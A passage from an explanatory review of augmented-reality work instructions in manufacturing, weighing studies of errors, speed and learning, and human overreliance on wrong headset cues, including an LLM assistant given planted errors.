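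- AR in a HoloLens headset.

In the headset, yellow frames led the wearer to the right place in the work area. A green box then marked the part to fetch, or a blue animated model showed where to put it. Each participant built the wing twice, using the same instructions both times, and the researchers counted parts that were wrong, misplaced, extra or missing. Most participants were engineering students or graduates. The table gives each group's median.

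| Instructions | People | Errors, first wing | Errors, second wing | Seconds, first wing | Seconds, second wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed screen | 13 | 7 | 4 | 1,868 | 1,259 |
| Tablet | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1,801 | 1,193 |
| Tablet with AR | 40 | 1 | 0.5 | 1,572 | 1,182 |
| Headset with AR | 35 | 1 | 0 | 1,328 | 1,026 |

On both wings, the headset group made significantly fewer errors than the two groups without AR. It did not make significantly fewer than the group using AR on a tablet, but both AR groups made so few errors that the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. The headset group was significantly faster than all the other groups on the first wing, but on the second it was significantly faster than only the fixed-screen group.

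Seven errors in 46 steps is about 15 percent, close to the error rate without an overlay in Tang's Duplo experiment. One error in 46 steps is about 2 percent, close to the rate with an overlay.

A good part of the improvement probably came from moving the instructions closer to the work. Richardson and colleagues had put the fixed screen in a corner, where people couldn't see it from the wing, to imitate factory practice. People who used the same pages on a tablet, without any overlay, made a median of three errors instead of seven. The AR groups had another advantage because they apparently saw the 46 steps one at a time, while the ordinary instructions put them on 14 pages. Neither study had a group that saw ordinary pictures one step at a time, so the effect of the overlay alone is unknown.

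The overlay seems to have helped most with exact positions and with parts that look alike. In the 2014 study, people using AR on a tablet made significantly fewer errors on two steps that involved placing washers and on one where they had to pick the right wiring harness from several similar ones. They took somewhat longer on a step where parts had to be stacked. The tablet drew virtual parts in front of real ones that should have hidden them, which probably made the order hard to see.

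### A headset group compared with earlier groups

Hoover and colleagues collected new data only for the headset. The results for the fixed screen and the ordinary tablet came from the 2014 study, and the results for AR on a tablet came from two later studies. Participants were not randomly assigned to a headset or a tablet, so anything else that changed between the studies could look like an effect of the headset.

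The tablet AR and headset tests were about two years apart, and in that time games such as Pokémon Go made AR familiar to the public. Hoover and colleagues suggest this as one reason headset users were less enthusiastic about recommending their instructions than tablet AR users had been. This familiarity could also have made the headset group faster. The 2014 and 2018 papers also define errors slightly differently, and the fixed-screen group has 15 people in one and 13 in the other.

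The finding that AR reduces errors still holds despite this problem, because Richardson and colleagues had already found a large difference between AR on a tablet and the fixed screen within a single study (p < 0.0001). The headset's advantage over the tablet, a 16 percent shorter time on the first wing, is less certain because it comes entirely from comparing groups in different studies. A company choosing between headsets and tablets would need an experiment that tested both together.

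Hoover, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Performance Impact of Using the Microsoft HoloLens 1*, repeat the 16 percent figure and recommend the headset for complex assembly, provided workers can switch the graphics off. In the 2018 paper, 26 percent of headset users complained that the tracking was not always precise, and 14 percent found the headset uncomfortable.

### Boeing's figures

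Boeing's best-known figure is an improvement of almost 90 percent in "first-time quality". *XR Drives Aerospace Excellence at Boeing*, by Laughlin, a Boeing employee, quotes it together with a 30 percent cut in building time. That article is largely about headsets, but AREA's *Augmented Reality Can Increase Productivity* shows that the 90 percent figure comes from the mock-wing study, which used tablets. AREA is an industry association for business users of AR, and Boeing is a member. The comparison group was the one that used the screen in the corner, so the 90 percent includes the benefit of bringing the instructions to the worker.

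According to Iowa State University's *Boeing's 3D Projects Invigorate IT, Manufacturing* (2015), the result still gave Boeing the business case for a pilot in a factory.

Electricians wiring a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 used to spread printed drawings on any free floor space, memorise the layout and walk back to rewire from memory, repeating this for about four hours. A HoloLens let them see the drawings in 3D where they worked. AREA's *Augmented Reality Headset* reports that the share of jobs that passed the first time rose from 50 to 97 percent. If so, the share that failed fell from 50 to 3 percent, a reduction of 94 percent.

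This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group and no stated number of jobs. The headset also wasn't the only change. Laughlin writes that the team interviewed the people involved, timed the work and redesigned the process to remove unnecessary steps, and that early tests of the new process showed an overall improvement of about 40 percent. A tablet with the same redesign might have achieved much of this improvement, since the old method made electricians work from memory.

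Coker's thesis *Use of Augmented Reality to Reduce Labor Hours in Aircraft Wiring* (2019) provides better evidence on the tanker. It compared labour hours, but not errors, for wiring jobs done with and without the HoloLens. Median hours were lower with the headset, and the hours varied less. Less experienced electricians seemed to benefit more, which fits the expectation that overlays help most when the work is new.

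Boeing later gave lower figures for broader use. By then it used AR at 15 sites, for installing equipment racks and inspecting drilled holes as well as for wiring. AR Insider (2022), reporting on a talk by a Boeing vice president at the trade show AWE, gives 88 percent "first-pass accuracy" and a 20 percent reduction in task time. Neither AR Insider nor the show's summary gives an earlier rate to compare the 88 percent with, so it isn't clear from these sources whether AR improved accuracy.

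The mock-wing study measured "first-time quality" as the number of errors per person, while the factory measures it as the share of jobs that are right at the first attempt. In the factory, a job with ten loose connectors therefore counts as one failure, the same as a job with one.

### No errors on Orion

Lockheed Martin, which builds the Orion spacecraft for NASA, reported an even better result. Shelley Peterson, who led its AR work, said there had been "zero errors or rework requests" on tasks done with a HoloLens since the company introduced the headsets at the end of 2017. The tasks included assembling four crew seats, and the headset displayed animations, engineering drawings and the correct tightness of each bolt on the seats. Microsoft, which sold the headsets, published her statement in 2020.

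The statement includes no control group and doesn't give the number of tasks the technicians did. The number matters because a short run without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* independent tasks rules out only error rates above about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent level. A hundred tasks without errors would therefore be just compatible with the 3 percent of tanker jobs that still failed at Boeing, since a 3 percent error rate would produce such a run about 5 percent of the time. A thousand tasks without errors would point to a rate below 0.3 percent.

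It would also help to know how often the same technicians made mistakes with paper drawings. They were specialists building a spacecraft, so they may have made very few.

The article contains two claims of a 90 percent time saving. The first is for marking the positions of hundreds of fasteners, which had required a lot of measuring by hand. The second is only for reading drawings and entering data, which took up about half of the technicians' time, so it would shorten the whole job by about 45 percent.

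### Drawings, procedures and inspectors

Aircraft and spacecraft work suits overlays because engineers have decided in advance what the finished product should look like. Boeing already had an exact 3D model of the tanker's wiring. Mechanics had been printing it on paper and then reconstructing the 3D layout in their heads. The headset showed them the original model, lined up with the inside of the aircraft. The work also had an approved order, so the software could show the right instruction at each step.

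The third condition is that someone other than the worker inspects the result. Boeing's *From ‘humble’ beginnings to team lead* profiles an electrician on the tanker who became a quality inspector, checking parts, assemblies and systems against their specifications. At a first-pass rate of 88 percent, about one job in eight is wrong at first. An aircraft maker can accept that rate only if it finds and corrects the faults before the aircraft flies.

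The companies' error figures, including Lockheed Martin's zero, also cover only the errors that someone noticed. If inspectors caught 80 percent of faulty jobs and rejected 3 percent of all jobs, another 0.75 percent of all jobs would be faulty and still pass.

Companies have begun to give inspectors AR too. AREA's *Augmented Reality Kit (BARK)* describes a system that Boeing has been developing since 2017. It guides technicians through wiring and structural assembly and helps inspectors spot discrepancies. An inspector who checks the work against the same model the technician used can find a wire in the wrong place, but will probably miss a mistake in the model itself.

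An Axios reporter who was a novice at inspecting engines tried an inspection of this kind at a Ford engine plant in 2024. In *Mixed reality hits the factory floor*, the reporter wears a HoloLens 2 and follows a glowing marker from one electrical connection to the next until finding a loose one. The loose connector may have been part of the training exercise, and one case is weak evidence of a catch rate, but it shows how an overlay can help a person find faults as well as avoid making them. The overlay could do this because someone at Ford had already listed every connection to check and knew what a good one looked like.

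### Industrial headsets in 2026

Most of these results come from the HoloLens, a headset that Microsoft stopped making in late 2024. Microsoft will fix bugs and security problems in the HoloLens 2 only until the end of 2027 (Foley, 2024, *HoloLens to Be Discontinued in 2027*). It will retire Guides, the headset's instruction software, a year earlier. Microsoft offers no alternative to Guides and advises customers either to look at other companies' products or to ask whether they need AR at all (Snodgrass, 2026, *Dynamics 365 Retiring Guides and Remote Assist, Move Before Dec. 2026*).

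The Magic Leap 2, a rival headset, is also leaving the market. Magic Leap stopped selling it directly in March 2026, and resellers can deliver it only until the end of the year. Williams (2026) reports in *Magic Leap Layoffs* that the company is cutting 269 jobs in the United States and will switch to supplying optical parts and engineering help to other makers of AR glasses.

No single product has replaced the HoloLens. One candidate is XREAL Aura, a pair of AR glasses. Treeview and VR Expert formed a partnership in September 2026 to help businesses develop and introduce applications for it (Auganix, *Treeview and VR Expert Target Enterprise XREAL AURA Rollouts*, 2026). These are still plans, and the glasses may differ from the HoloLens in comfort, field of view and registration, so we can't assume that error rates measured with the HoloLens apply to them.

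Tablets are another option, and Boeing's system already runs on both tablets and headsets. If the mock-wing results hold in a factory, a company that switches back from headsets to AR tablets would lose some speed on unfamiliar jobs but little accuracy. Its workers would also lose hands-free use, which matters more in a cramped aircraft than at a table.

The headset may not be the main obstacle to wider use. Alagusundaram (2026), in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, argues that adoption depends more on software that can recognise equipment, connect to its live data and support work across many machines. Someone also has to write the instructions. Williams (2026), in *Turning Company Manuals into AI Work Instructions*, reports that the software company Campfire has previewed Spark, a tool that uses AI to turn manuals and digital models into work instructions. Experts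 remain responsible for checking these instructions. They are therefore overseeing an AI system's work, and any mistake they miss could reach every worker who follows the instructions.

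## The factory trial in which the glasses were taken away

Most figures on industrial headsets come from people who are wearing one. Wuttke, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing the Bigger Picture?*, also measured how people worked after taking the device off. They ran the experiment in a technology company's plant, with two tasks from electronic device production, one easy and one difficult. The tasks were new to all 50 participants. Half got their instructions on paper and half through smart glasses. Both groups first worked with the instructions and then repeated the work without them. At the end, participants suggested improvements to the production process, and company experts rated the suggestions.

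On the difficult task, people with glasses needed 43.8 percent less time than people with paper. On the easy task they needed about 15 percent less, according to *Employees with AR glasses work faster but do not fully internalize tasks*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, where Wuttke is a professor. When both groups repeated the difficult task without instructions, the people who had worn glasses took 23 percent longer than the paper group. The paper group also went on improving faster, so the glasses group didn't catch up with practice.

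Suppose the difficult task takes 20 minutes with paper instructions, and someone who learned it from paper can later do it from memory in 10. At the trial's percentages, the glasses save almost 9 minutes each time a worker uses them, but add 2.3 minutes each time the worker later does the task from memory. About four repetitions from memory would cancel the time saved in one guided repetition. Workers who keep the glasses on avoid this slowdown, so the result matters most to companies that use glasses only for training.

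The company's experts found the paper group's suggestions significantly more useful. This part of the trial most resembles an overseer's job, because a person who wants to improve a procedure has to ask whether its steps are right. Wuttke said that the glasses had "served as a crutch" and had kept people from understanding the task more deeply. Another possible explanation is that people who struggled with paper instructions came across more problems worth fixing.

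The trial has two weaknesses as evidence about learning. It covered only a short period, according to the Badger Herald, a student newspaper that reported co-author Enno Siemsen's account of the results, so the gap might have closed over weeks of normal work. The glasses group also had less time to learn. If both groups did the difficult task equally often with instructions, the glasses group spent little more than half as long on it before the unaided test. The total-time hypothesis in psychology holds that how much people remember depends on how long they study. Part of the 23 percent gap may therefore come from shorter practice, and the gap might shrink if the glasses group used the time it saved for a few more repetitions.

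### The guidance hypothesis

The trial's main result resembles a well-known prediction from research on motor learning, the study of how people acquire skilled movements. Learners in these experiments practise a movement and get feedback on it, such as how far they missed a target. The guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni and colleagues published in 1984, predicts that people who get feedback after every attempt will do better during practice than people who get it less often, but worse later, when there is no feedback. Researchers call this switch a reversal effect, and the usual explanation is that learners come to depend on the feedback. Because of this effect, researchers judge learning by a later test, preferably about a day after practice, rather than by performance during practice.

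The evidence for this textbook hypothesis is weak. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of giving less feedback, either during practice or afterwards, and concluded that most of the experiments were far too small to detect one. Another analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covered 37 studies. People who had received less feedback did better by 0.21 standard deviations in delayed tests and by 0.06 in immediate ones. These results are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

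Individual experiments disagree on whether more frequent feedback helps people learn. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned an unfamiliar arm movement with the help of sounds, and those who heard the sounds all the time retained it better than those who heard them half the time. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practised a balancing task, and those who got feedback on 67 percent of attempts improved, while those who got it on every attempt did not.

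Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) reviewed the literature and concluded that the reversal effect appears only in particular laboratory tasks and after extensive practice. *Bimanual Coordination Learning with Different Augmented Feedback Modalities and Information Types* cites an aiming experiment by Proteau and colleagues in which people who had practised longer depended more on the feedback. Experiments with headsets rarely last more than a few sessions, so they could miss a dependence that takes months to develop.

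Even if the guidance hypothesis is true, it doesn't explain the factory trial well. The hypothesis is about the difference between getting a lot of feedback and getting less, whereas both groups in the factory had instructions for the whole task. The instructions differed in how much work they took to use. Someone with a sheet of paper has to find the right part and work out how the picture corresponds to the bench, and glasses can do some of this for the wearer.

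Wuttke and colleagues draw on research about memory instead, including Craik and Lockhart's 1972 theory that people remember things better when they process them more deeply, for example by thinking about their meaning. This explanation fits better because it accounts for the poorer suggestions as well as the slower work. It is also similar to the one Pietschmann and colleagues favoured for the mistakes people made with holograms while building a Lego car. Both explanations are still guesses about what went on in people's heads.

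### Welding with live feedback

Welding is a better test of the guidance hypothesis, because the headset in *WeldAR* gave feedback on a movement. It showed 24 novices whether they were holding the torch at the right distance and angles and moving it at the right speed. Those who had trained with it beat the video group in the first unaided test, although the guidance hypothesis predicts that they would do poorly without it. The researchers conclude that the headset was not a "temporary crutch", the opposite of Wuttke's conclusion about his glasses.

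Their evidence doesn't fully support this. They write that performance did not decay at all when the guidance was removed, but they base that on two unaided tests, one after training with the headset and one after further training with video. Comparing those tests can't show how much performance people lost when the headset's feedback was taken away. In the practice sessions, where such a comparison is possible, the same people became somewhat less accurate when they switched from the headset to video (p = 0.027). Each person also completed all the training and testing in a single visit of about 90 minutes, while the guidance hypothesis is mainly about later tests.

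Still, the novices did learn something from the headset, and the interviews suggest how. Twenty of them mentioned sound as a cue, and one said the arc made a continuous sound when the torch was at the right distance. Some began to rely on such cues instead of the graphics, and six said the graphics then became a distraction. A welder can still hear the arc without the headset, but an assembly worker without the glasses has no such cue for which part comes next and has to remember it.

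The headset also showed warnings mainly when a learner went outside the target range, so the warnings became less frequent as the learner improved, unlike instructions that appear at every step.

### Windshield repairs four weeks apart

*Productivity and learning effects of augmented reality head-mounted displays* (Gürerk, Bohné and Alvarez Alonso, 2025) studied a real repair over a longer period. At a training centre in Zaragoza, Spain, apprentices aged 15 to 23 repaired damaged car windshields. An expert had fired a metal ball at each windshield with a rubber band to imitate the damage from a flying stone, and later scored each repair from 1 to 25. The analysis covers 23 apprentices, 11 with smart glasses and 12 with smartphones. They did the repair twice, four weeks apart, and didn't know after the first round that there would be a second.

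Both devices ran nearly the same app, which showed a few lines of text for each step until the user tapped a button. The glasses displayed this text on a small screen without aligning it to the windshield. The experiment therefore tested having text in view without holding a phone, and its results don't carry over to overlays.

| Device | Minutes, first round | Minutes, second round | Quality, first round | Quality, second round |
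|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart glasses | 49.4 | 34.9 | 19.2 | 16.6 |
| Smartphone | 47.9 | 40.1 | 15.9 | 19.3 |

In the first round, the two groups were about equally fast, and the glasses group did significantly better repairs. Four weeks later, the glasses group was significantly faster, but its average repair quality score was now lower than the smartphone group's. Both that difference (p = 0.13) and the fall in the glasses group's own score (p = 0.17) could be due to chance.

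Gürerk and colleagues suggest that the apprentices with glasses may have hurried. In the second round, those who took longer tended to score higher, while time made no difference in the smartphone group. The evidence is weak because it comes from 11 people. Three apprentices also worked side by side in each session, so one who finished early may have pressured the others.

The apprentices used the same device in both rounds, so the experiment doesn't measure what they could have done without it. The result is therefore not a second case of people learning less with glasses. The glasses group may have become faster because its members remembered the repair, or because people who roughly know a job can get what they need from a quick glance at the text. The study does show that a company shouldn't judge glasses by the quality of work on the first day.

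### Tests a day, a week and a month later

In *Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work*, Büttner and colleagues taught people to build a pneumatic model from a construction kit in 23 steps, with projected instructions, a paper manual or a personal trainer. Learners had a strong reason to remember the task, because the researchers told them to learn it by heart and let them stop only when they could do it without help. People with projected instructions could switch off parts of the help as they improved, and in the last stage they saw a message only when they made a mistake.

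One day later, they built the model from memory. The projection group made 4.4 errors on average, the paper group 5.6, and those who had learned from the trainer 0.9. The difference between projection and paper could be chance. Everyone who made a mistake then practised again. After a week, the averages were 2.0 errors with projection, 2.4 with paper and 2.8 with the trainer, and the differences were no longer significant.

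The equal results after a week are due in large part to this extra practice, since the groups that had remembered less on the second day got more of it. Each group also had only seven to nine people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Büttner and colleagues left out of the analysis two people with paper manuals who had learned the task wrongly without noticing. Nobody in the projection group learned it wrongly, because the system pointed out each mistake. Including those two people would have made the comparison more favourable to projection.

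Other studies found that people learned more with a headset. One was the HoloLens experiment in *Comparing hmd-based and paper-based training* (Werrlich, Ginger and colleagues, 2018), which measured how well training in engine assembly transferred. *Does augmented reality help in industrial training?* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gave 44 people the same text and 3D models, but only half of the people saw them through a HoloLens. The HoloLens group took longer to finish the task and to read the text, but remembered more, especially after a month. *The Effect of Interactive Manufacturing Work Instructions as a Training Tool* (Yun) compared AR, interactive 3D documents and paper. All three were equally efficient for training, but people trained with AR had better long-term recall than those trained with paper.

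The advantage doesn't always last or appear at all. *Augmented vs. Traditional Instruction in Manufacturing Assembly* (O'Leary, 2024), an Auburn University dissertation, tested paper, projection and two kinds of headset display on 54 people. Those with AR generally made fewer errors and were slower at first, but the results for recall and retention were mixed. O'Leary tested retention several weeks later on people who volunteered to return, and they may have remembered more than those who didn't. In *MRATTS* (2026), learners of acupuncture points scored higher with a headset than with a textbook immediately after training, but no higher six months later.

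Tests without the device are unusual, even in surgery, where trainees eventually have to operate on patients. *Augmented Reality–Enhanced Simulation in Surgical Education* reviewed 30 studies and found that only four measured whether skills lasted. *Towards the target and not beyond* (2025) did remove every visual aid from a simulated brain operation before testing people. Those who trained with 2D and 3D guides improved, but the test was short-term.

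### Faster learners who made more errors

The 23 percent in the factory trial is a difference in time. An experiment with engineering students, reported in *Exploring augmented reality for worker assistance versus training* (Moghaddam, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), shows why counting errors also matters. Ten students used a HoloLens 2 and ten used paper instructions to assemble part of a marine engine on three separate days. A few days later, the groups swapped instructions and assembled it once more.

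As in the factory, the paper group sped up more. By the third round it took 12 minutes, while the headset group took about 17. Moghaddam and colleagues suspect that the students with paper had begun to work from memory while those with headsets were still going through the videos and animations. But the paper group made an average of 1.9 errors in that round, compared with 0.3 in the headset group. When the paper group put on headsets for the fourth round, its average fell to 0.4 errors and its time rose to 18 minutes.

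The headset group stayed at 0.3 errors after switching to paper, and was no slower. This shows that the students didn't need the headset to avoid errors. But they still had paper instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about memory than a test without instructions would be.

Experienced workers may not need the headset for long. *Augmenting Learning with Augmented Reality* (2023) reports that most people in this experiment felt completely independent of AR after two or three rounds, and concludes that AR is of little use for routine tasks. Büttner and colleagues cite a long-term study by Funk and colleagues in which workers who kept using projected instructions after learning the job became slower and found the work more demanding.

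### Practice time and the need to remember

Accounting for practice time reduces the apparent disagreement between the studies. The table compares AR with paper or, for welding, with video. Yang, Mao and colleagues describe their comparison only as ordinary training.

| Study | Practice with AR | Later test | Result for the AR group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuttke and colleagues | Much shorter on the difficult task | No instructions | 23 percent slower |
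| Büttner and colleagues | About as long | No instructions, after a week | About as many errors |
| *WeldAR* | Same number of welds | No feedback, same visit | More accurate |
| Moghaddam and colleagues | Longer from the second round | Paper instructions, after a few days | Fewer errors |
| Yang, Mao and colleagues | Longer | Up to about a month later | Better retention |

People learned less with AR in the one study where it made practice much shorter, and as much or more where practice took as long or longer. The total-time hypothesis would predict this pattern, but five studies can't establish the hypothesis because they also differ in the task, the device and what the researchers measured.

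It also matters whether learners have to recall the task during training. Büttner and colleagues required this, and Werrlich, Nguyen and Notni (2018) tested something similar. Both of their groups trained in headsets, but one also had to pass a quiz on choosing the right parts before doing the assembly. That group took 17 percent longer to train and made 79 percent fewer mistakes in the order of the steps. Since both groups used headsets, AR itself can't explain the difference. The extra training time might explain part of it, but it was a small increase for such a large drop in mistakes.

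Workers who wear the glasses ordinarily have little reason to recall anything, because the next instruction is always in view. Pilots who rely on an autopilot face a similar risk of losing skills they seldom use. Wuttke has suggested that the glasses could show workers questions or even deliberate errors to make them think. A simpler remedy would be to have workers take the glasses off now and then during training. Researchers could test whether that is enough by repeating the factory trial and letting the glasses group practise, partly without the glasses, for as long as the paper group.

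## When the instruction in the headset is wrong

Most headset experiments give people only correct instructions, so they can't show what happens when the display is wrong. In a factory, the display will sometimes be wrong because an engineer entered the wrong part, the tracking drifted, or software that writes instructions produced a false one. A worker who keeps this in mind has to compare the display with the manual and the parts on the bench, which is close to the job of overseeing an AI agent.

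### A juice mixer with three wrong instructions

For the University of Vienna master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) planted wrong instructions in a headset to see who would follow them. The experiments took place in Graz on the Juice Mixer, a laboratory rig that imitates an industrial machine. It uses coloured water as "juice" and has six vessels, temperature and pH sensors, and a panel of switches for the pumps.

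Participants wore a HoloLens 2 headset that showed a PDF manual beside a chat window for an assistant that ran on a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants asked the assistant questions aloud, and it answered in text and speech. The headset also drew wireframe boxes around the relevant parts of the rig. Everyone did three tasks in the same order. Task A was a simple mixing recipe, task B included finding a faulty pump, and task C required them to notice and correct a mismatch between the rig and the manual.

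In a first study with 36 people, half had the assistant and the manual, and the other half had only the manual. The assistant's guidance was highly accurate. Trust stayed at about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 in both groups.

For the second study, Rejc recruited 18 new people and gave the assistant an altered manual for task A, with errors in 3 of the 16 substeps. The assistant now instructed people to:

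- fill the smaller vessel with plain water, although the same answer assigned red water to that vessel and the plain water belonged in the larger one;
- put the sensors into the vessels and then the lid on top, instead of fitting the lid and inserting the sensors through its ports;
- use the switch for pump 3 instead of pump 4.

The PDF manual stayed correct, and the matching page appeared beside the chat whenever the assistant answered. Participants could have caught the errors by reading that page, but nobody had warned them to expect any. The assistant's instructions for tasks B and C were all correct.

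Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction. Five followed one, two followed two and four followed all three. Together, the 18 people followed 21 of 54 wrong instructions, or 39 percent. Following or accepting a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance.

The remaining 61 percent resembles an overseer's catch rate, but may overstate it. Someone who fitted the lid first out of common sense counts as having avoided the error, even if she never noticed that the assistant was wrong. Rejc also did not count how often people rejected a correct instruction, so there is no figure for false alarms.

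### Trust before and after the errors

The table compares the people who followed at least one wrong instruction with those who followed none.

| Average per person | Followed at least one (11 people) | Followed none (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before the tasks (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Trust after task A | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Trust after task C | 2.86 | 2.17 |
| Substeps done correctly, task A | 69% | 94% |
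| Substeps done correctly, task B | 89% | 96% |
| Substeps done correctly, task C | 77% | 88% |
| Seconds looking at the manual, task A | 333 | 289 |
| Seconds looking at the chat, task A | 365 | 291 |

People who trusted the assistant more had followed more of its wrong instructions (correlation 0.59, p = 0.01). In a simple regression, each extra point of trust was associated with 2.2 times as many wrong steps. The link was no longer significant once the regression included the other factors, such as experience with AR and AI. However, 18 people are too few for a regression with seven factors.

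Rejc concludes that people who trust an AI system more may be more vulnerable to its errors. But people gave these trust ratings after task A, when they had already followed or avoided the wrong instructions. Those who had just noticed three errors had good reason to rate the assistant low. Before the tasks, the two groups' ratings were close together. The results therefore fit the opposite explanation at least as well, that noticing the errors lowered people's trust. However, the questionnaire was less reliable before the tasks than after them, so it could have missed an initial difference.

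Trust fell significantly during the experiment and didn't recover during two tasks with correct guidance. It seems to have fallen further among the people who avoided the errors, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

The comparison with the first study also needs care, because nearly half of the gap in trust after task A existed before the assistant had made any planted errors. Before the tasks, average trust was 3.08 among the people who would get the wrong instructions and 3.48 among those who would use the accurate assistant. After task A, the averages were 2.63 and 3.51.

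Following wrong instructions correlated with much poorer performance in task A (-0.76). This is partly true by definition, because the three altered substeps count towards the score. The 11 people who followed wrong instructions followed 1.9 each on average, which would account for about 12 of the 25 percentage points between them and the people who followed none. They also got about three other substeps wrong, compared with about one in the other group. The planted errors may have caused some of these mistakes, like the dependent errors in Tang's Duplo experiment. But the people who followed wrong instructions also scored lower in tasks B and C, where the assistant was right, so they may have been less careful or less skilled.

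### Looking at the manual and checking it

The headset recorded how long people looked at the chat window and at the manual. Rejc treated time on the manual as a sign of checking and reports that people with more trust looked at it less. That result combines the three tasks, counting each person three times, which makes chance findings more likely. The link was not significant in any single task.

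Time spent looking at the manual also wasn't clearly correlated with following wrong instructions (correlation -0.10, p = 0.71). In task A, people who followed them looked at the manual for an average of 44 seconds longer than people who didn't. Gaze time is a poor measure of checking, because a person can look at a page to find a picture of the pump, or out of confusion, without comparing it with what the assistant has just said.

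The errors seem to have led people to consult the manual more. Participants looked at it for 316 seconds on average in task A, about twice as long as people with the accurate assistant did in the first study. Those who avoided the wrong steps didn't report a higher mental workload than the others.

A study of eighteen people from one city can't settle any of this. They were 30 years old on average, knew AI systems fairly well, had hardly used AR, and stood to lose only some coloured water if they made a mistake. They were also grouped by what they did in task A, not at random, so any difference between the two groups could have existed beforehand. The count of wrong instructions people followed is more reliable than the explanations for it, but with so few people, the true share could be well above or below 39 percent.

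### An arrow to the wrong object

The Juice Mixer study had no group that got the same wrong instructions without a headset, so it doesn't show whether AR makes people more likely to follow them. Visual search experiments come closer to answering this because they compare different kinds of cue. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022), people wearing a HoloLens 2 sat in a room and searched for one of 32 objects made of toy blocks. An arrow that always pointed to the right object cut the average search time from 10.2 seconds to 4.9 and the error rate from 18.8 to 7.3 percent.

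A simple model explains the time saved. If a person inspects *n* similar objects one by one, each inspection takes *T* seconds and she finds the target halfway through on average, the search takes

*a* + *nT*/2

seconds, where *a* is the time needed to confirm the find and respond. With an arrow she has only one object to inspect, so the time falls to *a* + *T*. The team estimated *a* at 4.6 seconds and *T* at 0.33, which gives about 10 seconds without the arrow and 5 with it. Almost all of the remaining time goes into confirming and responding. If the arrow is wrong, confirmation is the only protection left.

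In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) then tested cues that were sometimes wrong. Fifty-six students took part. In each trial, a student saw a picture of an object for five seconds and then looked for it in a room with 48 objects. Students worked without help or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the object, a small map with the object highlighted, or the picture itself, which stayed in view.

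For half of the students, the object in the picture was missing from the room in 17 percent of the trials. A lookalike that differed in two features, such as colour and shape, replaced it, and the arrow and the map led to the lookalike. The correct response was to report that the object was missing. These students were warned in the instructions that the cues might not be reliable.

Students gave the right answer in 89 percent of trials when the arrow was correct and in 13 percent when it was wrong. Results with the map were almost the same. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80 to 43 percent (one sentence in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* gives 57, but the paper later states an error rate of about 60 percent, which fits 43). The researchers attribute most of the errors with the arrow and the map to automation bias. The arrow did not cause every error, since students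 were also wrong in about a third of trials without any cue.

The warning had little visible effect. Students with unreliable cues were as fast overall as those whose cues were always right. They took longer when a cue was wrong, so some of them probably hesitated. But they still usually chose the lookalike when the cue was an arrow.

The comparison unfairly favors the picture, which kept showing the correct object while the arrow pointed to the wrong one. Students with the picture could compare it with what they saw in the room, while students with the arrow had to rely on memory. Keeping a correct reference in view therefore seems to help people catch errors, although more than half still missed them. Many people on the Juice Mixer also followed wrong instructions even though the correct page was next to the chat.

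At the experiment's error rate, students with the arrow would still be right more often overall, in about 76 percent of all trials compared with 65 percent without a cue. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the arrow would improve overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about two thirds of the time. These averages count all errors equally, so a company that can tolerate many small mistakes but not one large one would also need to know which kind the arrow causes.

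### Graphics in the wrong place

A misaligned overlay turns a correct instruction into a wrong one. How easily a worker notices depends on where the graphic lands. An arrow that floats in empty air, or marks a machine on the far side of the hall, is obviously wrong. An error of half a centimetre, which may have happened with the Lego car, is harder to notice because the wrong spot can look just as plausible as the right one, much as with the lookalike objects. Warden and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mifsud and colleagues in which people often failed to notice errors in a directional cue.

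People can work with graphics that are visibly but slightly misaligned. About a quarter of those who built the mock aircraft wing in a headset complained about imprecise tracking, yet the group made very few errors. They could see both the hologram and the real part, and presumably corrected for the misalignment.

On the Juice Mixer, trust fell after the assistant made errors and stayed low when its answers were correct again. If drifting graphics have the same effect, workers will probably lose trust in a headset that is visibly inaccurate, even where its errors do no harm, and keep trusting one whose errors are too small to see. Neither the Juice Mixer study nor the search experiments tested this prediction by deliberately shifting an overlay and measuring trust. If it holds, a worker's trust in a headset is a poor guide to how accurate its overlays are.

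### Correct cues and missed targets

Even a correct overlay can make people miss something. Tang suspected this effect, called attention tunnelling or attention capture, in the Duplo experiment. The best evidence for it comes from military research.

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), eight soldiers and eight civilians searched hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines in a virtual-reality room that simulated a helmet display. For half of the targets, an arrow showed the direction and a frame then marked the target. Occasionally, the terrain also contained a nuclear device. Participants knew that reporting it was their top priority, but they did not expect it in any particular scene.

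The cues helped people find the expected targets but made them more likely to overlook the nuclear device. The device's importance didn't make it easier to spot, because people noticed what they expected to see. They missed it somewhat less often when the graphics were registered to the terrain than when they stayed at a fixed place on the display.

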